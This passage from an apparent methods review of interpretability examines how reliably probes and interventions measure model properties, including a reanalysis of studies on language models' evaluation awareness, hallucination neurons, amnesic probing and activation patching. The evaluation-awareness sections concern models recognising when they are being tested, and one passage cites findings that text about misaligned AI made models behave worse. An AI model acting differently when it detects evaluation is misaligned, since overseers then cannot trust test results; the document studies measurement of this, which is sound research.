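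The near-perfect agreement across items is partly due to the experiment's design. Both sides of the contrast contain the same task text, so subtracting one average from the other removes most of the tasks' contribution. In an earlier set of contrasting prompts with more varied wording, a direction built from a single item had a cosine of only 0.138 with the direction from the full set.

### Dividing up the variance

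Generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, estimates how much each choice contributes to a score. As Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains, the researcher first decides what the scores should tell apart, which is called the object of measurement. In Noël's study this is the models. A facet is a condition that could equally well have been different, here the framing and the block of test items. Each score is then a sum:

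score = overall mean + model + framing + items + (model × framing) + (model × items) + (framing × items) + remainder

The model × framing term captures cases where two framings rank the models differently. Each term has a variance, called its variance component. Let M be the variance between models, MF and MI the variances of the model × framing and model × items terms, and R the variance of the remainder. The reliability of a ranking based on k framings and n blocks of items is

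reliability = M / (M + MF/k + MI/n + R/(kn))

A framing that raises every model's score equally leaves the ranking unchanged, so the framing term itself is left out when a study ranks models. It is included when a study reports absolute scores, which are therefore less reliable.

In Noël's main experiment, the choice of model accounted for 0.8 percent of the variance in the scores. The usual design, with one framing and one sample of items, had a reliability of 0.018, where 1 is perfect. The 36 framings hardly agreed on how to rank the four models. Their coefficient of agreement was 0.066, where 0 means unrelated rankings and 1 means identical ones.

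The formula shows why more test items can't repair this. Noël's figures imply that if M is 1, MF is about 46 and MI about 3.4. With a single framing and unlimited items, the terms with n disappear and the reliability is

1 / (1 + 46) = 0.021

With unlimited framings and the four blocks of items that Noël used, it is

1 / (1 + 3.4/4) = 0.54

By convention, a reliability of 0.80 is acceptable, which requires the error terms to total no more than a quarter of M. With four blocks of items, the items alone contribute 0.85 to that total, so adding framings could not raise reliability to 0.80. Even with unlimited items, a researcher would need about 184 framings to bring MF/k down to 0.25.

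Noël's recommendation of about nine framings is much lower because it assumes larger differences between the models. Published scores for these four models span 0.102, but their scores averaged over Noël's framings span only 0.023. Nine framings suffice if the true differences are as large as the published ones. The estimate of ten framings doesn't need this assumption because it comes from the OLMo-2 models, where the measured differences were larger. When Noël analysed the evaluation and deployment framings as separate facets, the requirement rose to 56 evaluation framings. Most studies use one framing, and even nine or ten is therefore an optimistic minimum.

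| Model family | Models | Range of correlations | Positive | Model's share of variance | Reliability, one framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

The table uses a slightly different calculation from the main analysis, so the reliability for Qwen2.5 is 0.012 instead of 0.018. The model's share differs by a factor of sixteen between families. On OLMo-2, five in six framings give an upward trend. These differences are uncertain because each family has only four to six models. In all three families, both upward and downward trends occur, the model × framing component is larger than the model component, and the reliability of a single framing is well below 0.80.

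The results also depend on Noël's choice of framings. One person wrote all twelve, and near-identical framings would have made the model's share look larger. Noël replies that the correlations in two published studies fall within the range of the 36 pairs (−0.988 to +0.939), so the framings are no more diverse than those in actual use. This is a weak defence, because almost any correlation would fall within that range.

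### Unstated steps in the pipeline

Published descriptions of a method leave open choices that their authors may not have noticed making. Noël wrote 12 versions of the scoring program that all fit the same published description. They differed in which layers they searched, whether they ignored tokens containing only spaces, whether they shortened long prompts and which line-ending characters they used. When Noël added the program version as a further facet, it accounted for 27.5 percent of the variance, more than any other component. During the project, changing only the line-ending characters reversed the sign of a main result.

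Brzezinka checked how the choice of clipping setting affects a label-free measure of how evenly activity is spread across a layer's neurons. With extreme values clipped at the 99th percentile, as in the paper, the measure separated famous from invented athletes with a score of 0.944 at the best layer of the smallest model. Three other settings gave 0.890 to 0.910, so the effect was present in every case but strongest with the paper's setting. But at the layer the paper reports, clipping at the 95th percentile lowered the score to 0.509.

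### A stable score can still be a wrong one

Averaging over many framings makes a score repeatable, but it doesn't show that the score measures evaluation awareness. Kishore demonstrates the difference with simulated grades for 120 written requests by learners of English. The grades are meant to measure the requests, so the choice of prompt and of the language model that does the grading are possible sources of error. Five runs with one prompt and one model agreed almost perfectly, yet a single grade had a reliability of only 0.74 once other prompts and models were taken into account. Averaging five runs raised the reliability to 0.78, while averaging four runs spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. But Kishore had also made the simulated graders favour long answers, and this bias was not visible in any of the reliability figures.

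Noël's test set has a similar weakness. The word-count classifier separated test prompts from user requests with an AUROC of 0.993, which fell to 0.515 when the labels were shuffled. It could recognize test prompts by words such as "choice", "would" and "say", and user requests by "write" and "message". Any direction that responds to this difference in wording will do fairly well.

Noël took a published set of paired contrasting answers and reversed the sign of the difference for randomly chosen pairs before averaging. The resulting directions come from the same prompts but no longer represent evaluation consistently. Their average scores were still 70 to 116 percent of the published values for the four Qwen2.5 models. The published scores are therefore weak evidence that a model represents evaluation, though it could still do so in a way that this test set can't reveal. Control tasks, described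 earlier, apply the same kind of comparison to trained probes.

### Two studies of evaluation awareness and model size

Noël re-examined two studies with conflicting conclusions. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and reported that evaluation awareness increases with size. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested 11 models and did not find this pattern. The best AUROC in Gemma 2 fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion, and in Qwen2.5 it rose and fell irregularly.

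The result of Chaudhary and colleagues still holds after the correction that Noël could apply. Picking the best layer accounted for about 30 percent of a typical score, but this part hardly grew with model size. Subtracting it lowered the correlation between score and size only from +0.600 to +0.561. Comparing the scores with those of meaningless directions would be a stronger test but would require running all the models again.

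The correction also does not address the choice to exclude the Qwen family from the main analysis. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded it because of its anomalous results, which they attributed to contamination, meaning that the models may have seen benchmark data in training. In the excluded results, which they report in an appendix, awareness does not increase with model size. Noël notes that the framing could produce the same anomaly. In half of the 36 pairs, the smaller Qwen2.5 models scored higher than the larger ones. Contamination should affect a model under every framing, so testing several framings could help distinguish the two explanations.

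Manek's main finding was that the best layer was near the end of the network in the 1.5B and 3B Qwen2.5 models, at 96 and 97 percent of its depth, but near the start in the 14B and 32B models, at 2 and 3 percent. Noël resampled the test items and found that the best layer moved across 26 percent of the network in the median model, and across up to 83 percent in one. Neighbouring layers score so similarly that changing a few items can change which layer scores highest. The data therefore don't identify the best layer precisely enough to support Manek's claim. The shift may still be real, since it is much larger than the movement Noël found in the median model. To show it, a study would have to report the range of best layers under resampling for each model.

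Noël attributes the disagreement about size to the framing prompts. Noël's experiment shows that framing can reverse such a trend, but not that it did so here, because both studies apparently used the same 203 pairs of contrasting prompts and the same test items. They tested different models, which could explain the disagreement by itself, as could differences in how they formatted the prompts.

Two of the score files released with the studies have their rows and columns swapped relative to the others. The sign of a published trend depends on which arrangement is correct, and this is still unresolved. Noël contacted both groups, but neither seems to have replied publicly. The reanalysis was possible only because both groups had released their files.

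### Neurons selected by a sparse probe

The analysis can also determine which parts of a model a study names. In 2025 Gao and colleagues reported that a very small set of neurons predicts when a model will hallucinate, that is, state something false as fact. They found these "hallucination neurons" with a sparse probe, a logistic regression that minimises

prediction error + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The second term penalises the weights, so most of them become exactly zero. The neurons with other weights are the ones the study names.

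Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on them. The penalty is |1| + |0| = 1 if one neuron gets all the weight, and |0.5| + |0.5| = 1 if they split it equally. Since the penalties are equal, small accidents in the data or the fitting procedure determine which neuron appears in the result. With squared weights, the penalties would be 1 and 0.5, so the probe would split the weight between them.

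Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, looked for this problem in Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 such neurons. They trained sparse probes on three sets of questions, using only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none. The probes, which kept between 4 and 10 neurons each, predicted hallucinations well on biomedical questions (AUROC 0.97) and general trivia (0.81), but less well on questions from web searches (0.63).

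Of the 22 neurons selected in total, 19 correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had not selected. When the researchers refitted the probes on resampled data, the overlap between selections (the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either) averaged 0.45 to 0.69. For two selections of ten neurons, 0.45 means that they share about six. When the researchers used squared weights instead, at most a quarter of the original neurons were still among the top-ranked ones, and for the web questions none were.

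The signal was more stable than the list of neurons. A probe trained on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.868 on the biomedical questions, although the probes for the two question sets had only four neurons in common. Many different selections of neurons can apparently be used to predict hallucination, so the prediction result still holds, but it doesn't show that the probe found a unique set of hallucination neurons.

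Switching off the selected neurons also slightly lowered the model's accuracy on trivia, from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, a drop that Cavus and colleagues found statistically significant. Switching off random neurons in the same layers gave 48.2 percent, so only about one percentage point of the drop seems specific to the selected neurons.

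## From information that can be read out to information the model uses

A probe that passes all the checks described so far (balanced texts, separated concepts, random networks and many prompts) shows that a property is decodable, meaning that a classifier can read it from the activations. The model uses the property only if changing it changes what the model does. Testing this requires intervening on the activations, but an intervention can easily change more than the researcher intended.

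### Decodable but unnecessary

A network can carry information that is useless for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task, and others on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They then used probes to distinguish past from present tense in new sentences, with different verbs for training and testing the probes. For one type of network, the probe was 82.8 percent accurate after the past-tense training and 82.9 percent after the ordinary training, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

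Most of the information about tense came from the word embeddings, which had been pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same type of network starting from random embeddings, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. That is still above chance, so the network apparently picked up some information about tense even though the task hardly required it.

These networks were far smaller than today's language models, which predict text, a task that tracking tense should help with. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 language models with up to 8 billion parameters. If syntax probes measure knowledge that models use, models with higher probe scores should make fewer grammatical errors. A probe's score was the share of cases in which it correctly identified which word depends on which in a sentence. The study tested the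 models' grammar on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable. A model is correct if it gives that sentence the higher probability.

For the best-known probe, a score 10 points higher went with a BLiMP accuracy only 1.3 points higher, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). A second type of probe gave almost the same result, and a third showed no relationship. Two of the probes predicted accuracy on one of 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement of words like "herself" with the noun they refer to. However, a control probe trained on word similarities rather than syntax also correlated strongly with one of the benchmark's tests. On four difficult tests, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe had found the link between words that determines the correct answer. The probe's success or failure matched the model's only 40 to 60 percent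 of the time.

The result means that a high probe score is poor evidence of grammatical ability, but it doesn't show that the models ignore the syntax the probes find. With 32 models whose BLiMP scores differ little, the study could have missed a moderate relationship between probe scores and BLiMP scores. A model might also need only one link in the syntax tree to choose the right verb, in which case the rest of the tree wouldn't affect its BLiMP score.

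### Reading a model's hidden steps

The difference between information that can be read out and information the model uses matters most when researchers have little other evidence, as with latent reasoning models, which do their intermediate steps in activations instead of written text. After reading a question, the model feeds its last activation (a "thought") back in as the next input, repeats this several times and then writes the answer. Researchers had interpreted the thoughts of one such model, Coconut, as a search through a graph, because the model's probabilities first spread over several candidate nodes and then concentrated on those that led to the target.

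*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a control model trained on Coconut's schedule but with fixed placeholder tokens instead of activations fed back. Altering the schedule while keeping the feedback reversed the pattern, so the feedback can't be what produces it.

They then removed the thoughts and measured accuracy, in percent, on graph problems and on arithmetic. All the models were versions of GPT-2 small.

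| Model | Graphs, with thoughts | Graphs, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, altered schedule | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI, another latent reasoner | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| placeholder tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

Accuracy after removal shows whether a model needs some information, but a model can use information that it doesn't need. Coconut needed its thoughts for arithmetic but not for the graph problems, the task in which researchers had seen a search. The version with the altered schedule was better at arithmetic without its thoughts, but it still used them when they were present. When Aswal and colleagues ran it on one problem and inserted all its thoughts from another, the output moved strongly towards the answer to the other problem.

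### Removing a property

Removing the thoughts deletes everything in them. To test a single property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove only the directions from which a probe can read it. If w is a probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the altered activation is

h′ = h − (w · h) w

which has no component along w. Another probe may still find the property along a different direction, so they train a new one on the altered activations, remove its directions too, and continue until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label. They then pass the result to the model's word-prediction layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

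They applied this to the last layer of BERT, where word accuracy was 94 percent before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
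| part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| end of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how accurately probes could read a property and how much that property mattered for word prediction. With only six properties, however, a rank correlation would have had to be nearly 0.9 to be significant. Probes could read phrase boundaries well, yet removing that information did not harm word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information did much more harm than removing random directions.

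The random control is necessary because the size of the intervention differs between properties. Across the rows, damage always rises with the number of directions removed, and properties with more labels need more directions removed. Ranking the properties by raw damage would therefore confuse a property's importance with the size of the intervention. For grammatical relations, the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and random removal did nearly as much damage.

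The result also depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in the table. When the word was hidden, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 percent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3 percent. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to guess a word from its context.

Removal can also damage correlated information, which is hard to avoid with this procedure. In the film-review data, length alone predicts sentiment with 90 percent accuracy. The procedure continues as long as any linear probe predicts the label that well, so it has to remove information about length along with sentiment. If the model then does worse, the loss of length information may be the reason. Balancing length across the classes before training the probes would prevent this.

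Elazar and colleagues checked for such damage by giving the true labels back to the model as extra inputs and retraining its word-prediction layer. Accuracy returned to at least 92 percent for five of the properties. It returned to only 74 percent for grammatical relations, so the procedure had clearly removed other information too. The check is somewhat lenient, because the extra inputs and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been removed.

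### Setting a property to another value

Instead of deleting a property, a researcher can change its value, for example from singular to plural. With a single direction, this means moving the activation to the other side of the probe's boundary:

h′ = h − (w · h) w + αw

The sign of α selects the new value and its size sets the strength of the change. The researcher then checks whether the model's behavior matches the new value. After "the boy with the keys", for instance, the model should now prefer "lock" to "locks". If the direction also reflects the number of "keys", the intervention will change that as well.

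Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, used sentences of this kind to measure how well such methods change only the intended property in BERT. They altered the subject's number in the activations and gave the new activations to separate validation probes. One probe read the subject's number, which should change, and the other read the number of the noun just before the verb, which should not. The two numbers were unrelated in the data for these probes.

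Let P be the validation probe's probabilities after the intervention, and let δ be half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Completeness measures how fully the intended change took place:

completeness when setting a value = 1 − δ(P, certainty of the new value)
completeness when removing a property = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) δ(P, equal probabilities)

where k is the number of possible values. If a probe still gives "singular" 0.83 and "plural" 0.17 after removal, δ is 0.33 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.33 = 0.34. Selectivity, which here has nothing to do with Hewitt and Liang's measure, is

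selectivity = 1 − δ(P_other before, P_other after) / m

where P_other concerns the property that should stay the same and m is the largest change possible. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS/(C + S), so a method that does nothing scores zero despite its perfect selectivity. The results for BERT's final layer, with each method at its best strength, include:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
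|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | sets a value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | sets a value, non-linear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | removes the property, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removes the property, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, the procedure used in amnesic probing, so the large difference in their results comes from AlterRep setting a value instead of removing it, as INLP does. No method was reliable at every layer. Non-linear methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in the last three.

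The low scores for removal may be partly due to the validation probes. Every subject in an English sentence has a grammatical number, so the probes were never trained on an activation without one, and their output in that case may be arbitrary. Canby and colleagues suggest this explanation and regard it as a flaw in the idea of removal. Their criticism is reasonable, because BERT's own word-prediction layer has never received such an activation either. They measured selectivity on only one other property, which is a more serious limitation because the true side effects could be larger.

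### Activations outside the normal range

Even an intervention that inserts only values from real runs can create an activation that no text would produce. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin, and a researcher takes the first coordinate from the activation (r, 0) and the second from (0, r). Both activations lie on the edge of the disc, but the combination (r, r) is outside it, at a distance of √2 r from the origin. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that this eventually happens for nearly every shape other than a box aligned with the axes.

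They also measured how three common methods, including shifts along a difference of means and reconstructions by sparse autoencoders, affect activations in real models. Each method moved the activations further from the natural distribution than chance differences between natural samples would explain. The methods still produced the expected behaviour, so success on the task is not evidence that the activations are natural.

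Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute. For example, if W is the next weight matrix and Wv = 0, adding v to the activation leaves the matrix's output unchanged. A shift is harmful if it activates a pathway that ordinary text leaves inactive, or if it alters behaviour in contexts the researcher didn't test. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the researcher's claim. An unusual pathway is acceptable if the aim is only to steer the output, but not if it is to learn how the model normally works. As a partial remedy, they penalise distance from natural activations when they search for the subspace to change. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the shift without lowering the accuracy of the intervention.

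### Patching along a dormant direction

Activation patching, which Marks and Tegmark used on "Chicago" and "Toronto", replaces a whole activation with one from another run. To locate a property more precisely, researchers often patch along a single direction v of length 1:

h′ = h + (v · h_source − v · h) v

Everything perpendicular to v stays as it was. The usual measure is whether the output changes to what the source prompt calls for.

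Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show with a tiny network how this can mislead. The network turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third passes x on to the output.

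We now run the network on x = 1 and patch from a run on x = 5 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and their projections onto v differ by 4/√2. The patch therefore adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output for x = 5, even though v leaves out the third number, the only one that normally carries the input to the output. The projections differ only because the disconnected first number differs, and the patch transfers half of that difference to the dormant second number.

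Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and then has John giving something to someone, the model correctly continues with "Mary". They searched the feed-forward part of one layer for a direction that would make the model act as if the names had appeared in the opposite order. An earlier study had found that this part contributed little to the task. For comparison, they also searched the full activation after the same layer. The table shows how far each patch reduced the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one, where 100 percent means even odds on average.

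| What they patched | Reduction in log-odds | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| whole feed-forward part | −8% | 0.0% |
| direction found in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| direction found in the full activation | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the feed-forward part had a considerable effect, while replacing all of that part's activity had almost none. That makes sense if the effect comes from mixing two runs. At least three quarters of the dimensions there have no influence on the output, so many directions there could be disconnected. The direction in the full activation kept most of its effect after its disconnected component was removed, so it is a much better candidate for what GPT-2 normally uses.

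### The reply to the subspace illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that these are ordinary facts about distributed representations. Natural activations also vary in disconnected directions, so a faithful direction may have a disconnected component. They argue that a test that removes this component would reject even the third number in the tiny network. Its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 with the remainder gives an output of only 1.8.

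That calculation uses the remainder at its reduced length of 0.45, but Makelov and colleagues' test rescales it to length 1 before patching along it. The output is then 5, and the third number passes. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 passes too, because the network has only one output and every direction that affects it leaves a remainder along the same line. The tiny example therefore can't show whether the test works. In GPT-2, where the feed-forward part has 768 outputs, the test did distinguish between the two directions.

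Wu and colleagues also regard a method that changes 4.2 percent of answers as having found nothing, because their own studies often reach around 85 percent. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of the network contribute to this signal, so one part that shifts the log-odds by almost half is important even if it rarely changes the answer. The low figure weakens the case that such a direction would fool a careful researcher, but it doesn't explain why a single direction should have more effect than the whole feed-forward part. The disagreement is partly about terms, since Wu and colleagues would call a real example interesting evidence of latent structure. A pathway that is active only during patching is still a confounder for a claim about how GPT-2 normally solves the task.

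### Two pathways that each suffice

Redundancy can mislead even if every activation stays within its normal range. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal parts copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

A researcher who sets A to 0 sees no change, because B still carries the input. The same happens with B. Testing one part at a time would suggest that neither matters.

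Researchers who look for circuits, the parts of a network that perform a task, often do the reverse and switch off everything outside the proposed circuit. The table shows the result to expect from each possible circuit in this test and in two other interventions.

| Proposed circuit | Y for X = 0 and 1, rest switched off | Y for X = 0, A set to 1 | Y for X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
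| B only | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| neither | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| actual network | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three circuits pass the usual test. Choosing the smallest doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are the same size and play the same role in the network. Setting A to 1 rules out "B only", and setting B to 1 rules out "A only". Both interventions patch in a value from a run with X = 1. They work where switching off fails because setting either one to 1 changes the output, while switching off just one leaves it unchanged.

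In this example, the interventions to try are obvious. Language models can have many redundant parts, some of which take over only when others fail. A researcher who has not found an intervention that distinguishes between the remaining explanations should report all of them.

### Alignment maps that fit random networks

Finding the right subspace by training adds another risk, because the search can be too flexible. In causal abstraction, researchers transform the activations with an invertible map to find which parts to swap, then undo the transformation after the swap. They usually restrict the map to rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the output agrees with the proposed algorithm.

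In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without such a restriction, practically any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. Their main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. A sufficiently complex map can then identify both inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's answer itself, and construct an activation that makes the network output that answer.

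The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. So Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps on Pythia models with random weights, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. Interchange accuracy on held-out sentences reached 100 percent, although the models couldn't do the task. With linear maps, accuracy came close to 100 percent only for the fully trained model. But in a simpler network, accuracy for one proposed algorithm stayed near 50 percent with every map they tried, probably because even the largest map was too small.

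Restricting the map to rotations avoids the problem but would miss any information that the model stores non-linearly. Interventions thus raise the same dispute as probes over how complex the method should be, and part of the remedy is the same. Researchers should also fit the map to a random network and report how accuracy changes as the map becomes more flexible.

### Controls for interventions

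Almost any large change to an activation will alter the output somehow, so researchers need to compare an intervention's effect with that of random changes of equal norm. The control in amnesic probing removes as many random directions as the probes chose, but this may not change the activation by the same amount. A random direction accounts on average for 1/768 of the squared length of a BERT activation, so 36 of them account for about 5 percent. The 36 directions chosen by the probes may account for far more if they include one of BERT's few dominant dimensions. Researchers should therefore rescale the random change until it moves the activation as far as the intervention did, and repeat this with many random directions to see how often the effect is as large.

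Testing an intervention at a range of strengths shows whether its effect appears only when the activation is far from normal. Aswal and colleagues multiplied the part of each thought that most affected the model's error by factors from 0 to 100, where 0 removes it and 1 leaves it unchanged, and did the same with random subspaces of equal dimension. In arithmetic, removing the chosen part hurt every model and removing a random part did not, which is good evidence that the models use the chosen part. Strongly amplifying either part changed answers about equally often, so at those strengths the test shows little more than that the model can be disrupted. On the graph problems, removing the chosen part had no effect, but in Coconut and the placeholder model, strongly amplifying it changed many more answers than amplifying a random part did. The chosen part could therefore influence those models'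 answers, although they did not need it.

Choosing the intervention strength with the largest effect is risky. For the non-linear methods that Canby and colleagues tested, BERT's accuracy fell most at strengths above the most reliable one, but those strengths also did more damage to the other property.

The researcher should also test behaviours that the property ought not to affect. If moving film-review activations along a sentiment direction makes "good" more likely than "bad", the same change should not affect verb agreement or simple arithmetic, or make the model more likely to call the review "long". If "long" does become more likely, the direction probably still encodes length, and the researcher can't attribute the shift towards "good" to sentiment alone.

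## What a quick exploratory analysis can support

Most projects begin with a hunch and a few numbers computed in an afternoon, without matched prompts, null models or carefully sized interventions. A short note on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, raises a question that could be explored this way. The note, posted alongside *Contra hard moral anti-realism*, an unrelated piece on ethics, calls a model's table of token embeddings "a machine ontology". Its writer would not want that table to associate AI with evil, especially if someone then prompts the model to play an AI, and suggests checking with many cosine similarities and some tests of behaviour.

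*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that what models learn about AI affects how they behave. The study trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text with varying amounts of discussion of AI behaving well or badly. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The experiment does not show whether the embeddings would have revealed the difference.

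### An imagined afternoon

The following study and its numbers are invented. An analyst downloads an open model and asks whether it associates AI with danger. The token embedding of "AI" has an average cosine similarity of 0.12 with ten threatening words, such as "threat" and "weapon", and 0.07 with ten household words, such as "spoon" and "curtain". The analyst then gives the model the words "AI is" and finds that the next word is six times as likely to be "dangerous" as "safe". Both results suggest that the model associates AI with danger.

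The hypothesis is still vague. "Associates" could mean only that the model has learned that people often mention AI and danger together, which is probably true of any model trained on recent news. A more interesting claim is that the model represents AI as more dangerous than comparable technologies, and that this affects what it writes. Each level of confounding offers another explanation for the positive result:

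| Level | Rival explanation | Observation that would favour the rival |
|---|---|---|
| texts | "AI" is a short capitalised abbreviation, like many names in news about weapons and spying | "TV" and "PC" score as high, and "artificial intelligence" scores lower |
| correlated concepts | the model represents AI as powerful or controversial, not as dangerous | "powerful" and "controversial" gain as much as "dangerous", and "poisonous" gains nothing |
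| probe and raw input | one of two word lists will always be a little closer | the gap is no larger than after shuffling the embeddings among words |
| geometry | "AI" is a hub, or matches the threatening words in frequency | "AI" is as close to reassuring words of the same frequency |
| probabilities | "dangerous" is likelier than "safe" after "is", whatever the subject | the odds are the same after "Cheese is" |
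| analyst's choices | the analyst settled on these words and this prompt after seeing some results | the gap disappears with words and prompts that somebody else chose beforehand |
| interventions, if the analyst adds one | any edit to the prompt shifts the probabilities | a paraphrase that changes as many tokens shifts them as much |

The correlated concepts are particularly hard to separate because a word can pick up a negative association from the words around it. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "cause", which people rate as neutral but often appears near words like "damage" and "illness". Such words still get negative results on tests of implicit association. "AI" could acquire a similar association from articles that mention its risks only to play them down.

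### A real study of twelve models

A published experiment shows how easily the imagined analyst could go wrong. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) compared the names of 14 academic fields with 30 short phrases about academic disciplines in general, ten positive ("The leading academic discipline"), ten neutral and ten negative ("The most disappointing academic discipline"). In each of 12 open models, they measured the cosine between the last-token activations of each field name and each phrase, then ranked the fields by average cosine.

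They had expected "Artificial Intelligence" to be close to the positive phrases, and it was, but it had the highest average similarity of any field to the neutral and negative phrases too. It ranked 6.2 places above the average of the other fields with positive phrases, 6.0 with neutral ones and 6.4 with negative ones. Its lead over Earth Science, the runner-up, was statistically significant only with negative phrases. An analyst who had tried only those phrases could have reported that language models are biased against AI.

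Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that "Artificial Intelligence" is something like a hub, but the number of words in each field's name may explain the result instead. The five fields closest behind AI were Earth Science, Computer Science and three branches of engineering, which all have two-word names, as "Artificial Intelligence" does. The eight fields with one-word names, such as Physics and Archaeology, were further behind with every kind of phrase. In a random order, the five two-word names would all come first only once in 1,287 times. It is hard to see why Earth Science would resemble "an academic discipline" more than Physics does, but a two-word name may resemble a longer phrase simply because it is a phrase too.

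This explanation is also exploratory. It comes from looking at the published results, so the figure of 1 in 1,287 overstates the evidence. Renaming the fields, for example to "AI" and "Physical Science", would be a quick way to test the explanation.

### How much a positive result is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a result should change the analyst's mind. Suppose the hypothesis has a probability of 0.2 beforehand, and the quick analysis gives a positive result for 90 percent of true hypotheses and 60 percent of false ones. These numbers are only illustrative. After a positive result, the probability is

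0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 = 0.27

The table compares this with a controlled test that detects true hypotheses equally well but gives a false positive only 5 percent of the time.

| Analysis | Positive if true | Positive if false | Probability after a positive result | Probability after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quick | 90% | 60% | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| controlled | 90% | 5% | 0.82 | 0.03 |

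Six independent confounders that each have a 14 percent chance of producing a positive result give a false-positive rate of 60 percent, since 1 − 0.86⁶ = 0.60. Removing one lowers the rate only to 53 percent, and a positive result then raises the probability that the hypothesis is true only to 0.30. With one confounder left, a positive result would raise it to 0.62, so the last few controls add much more than the first.

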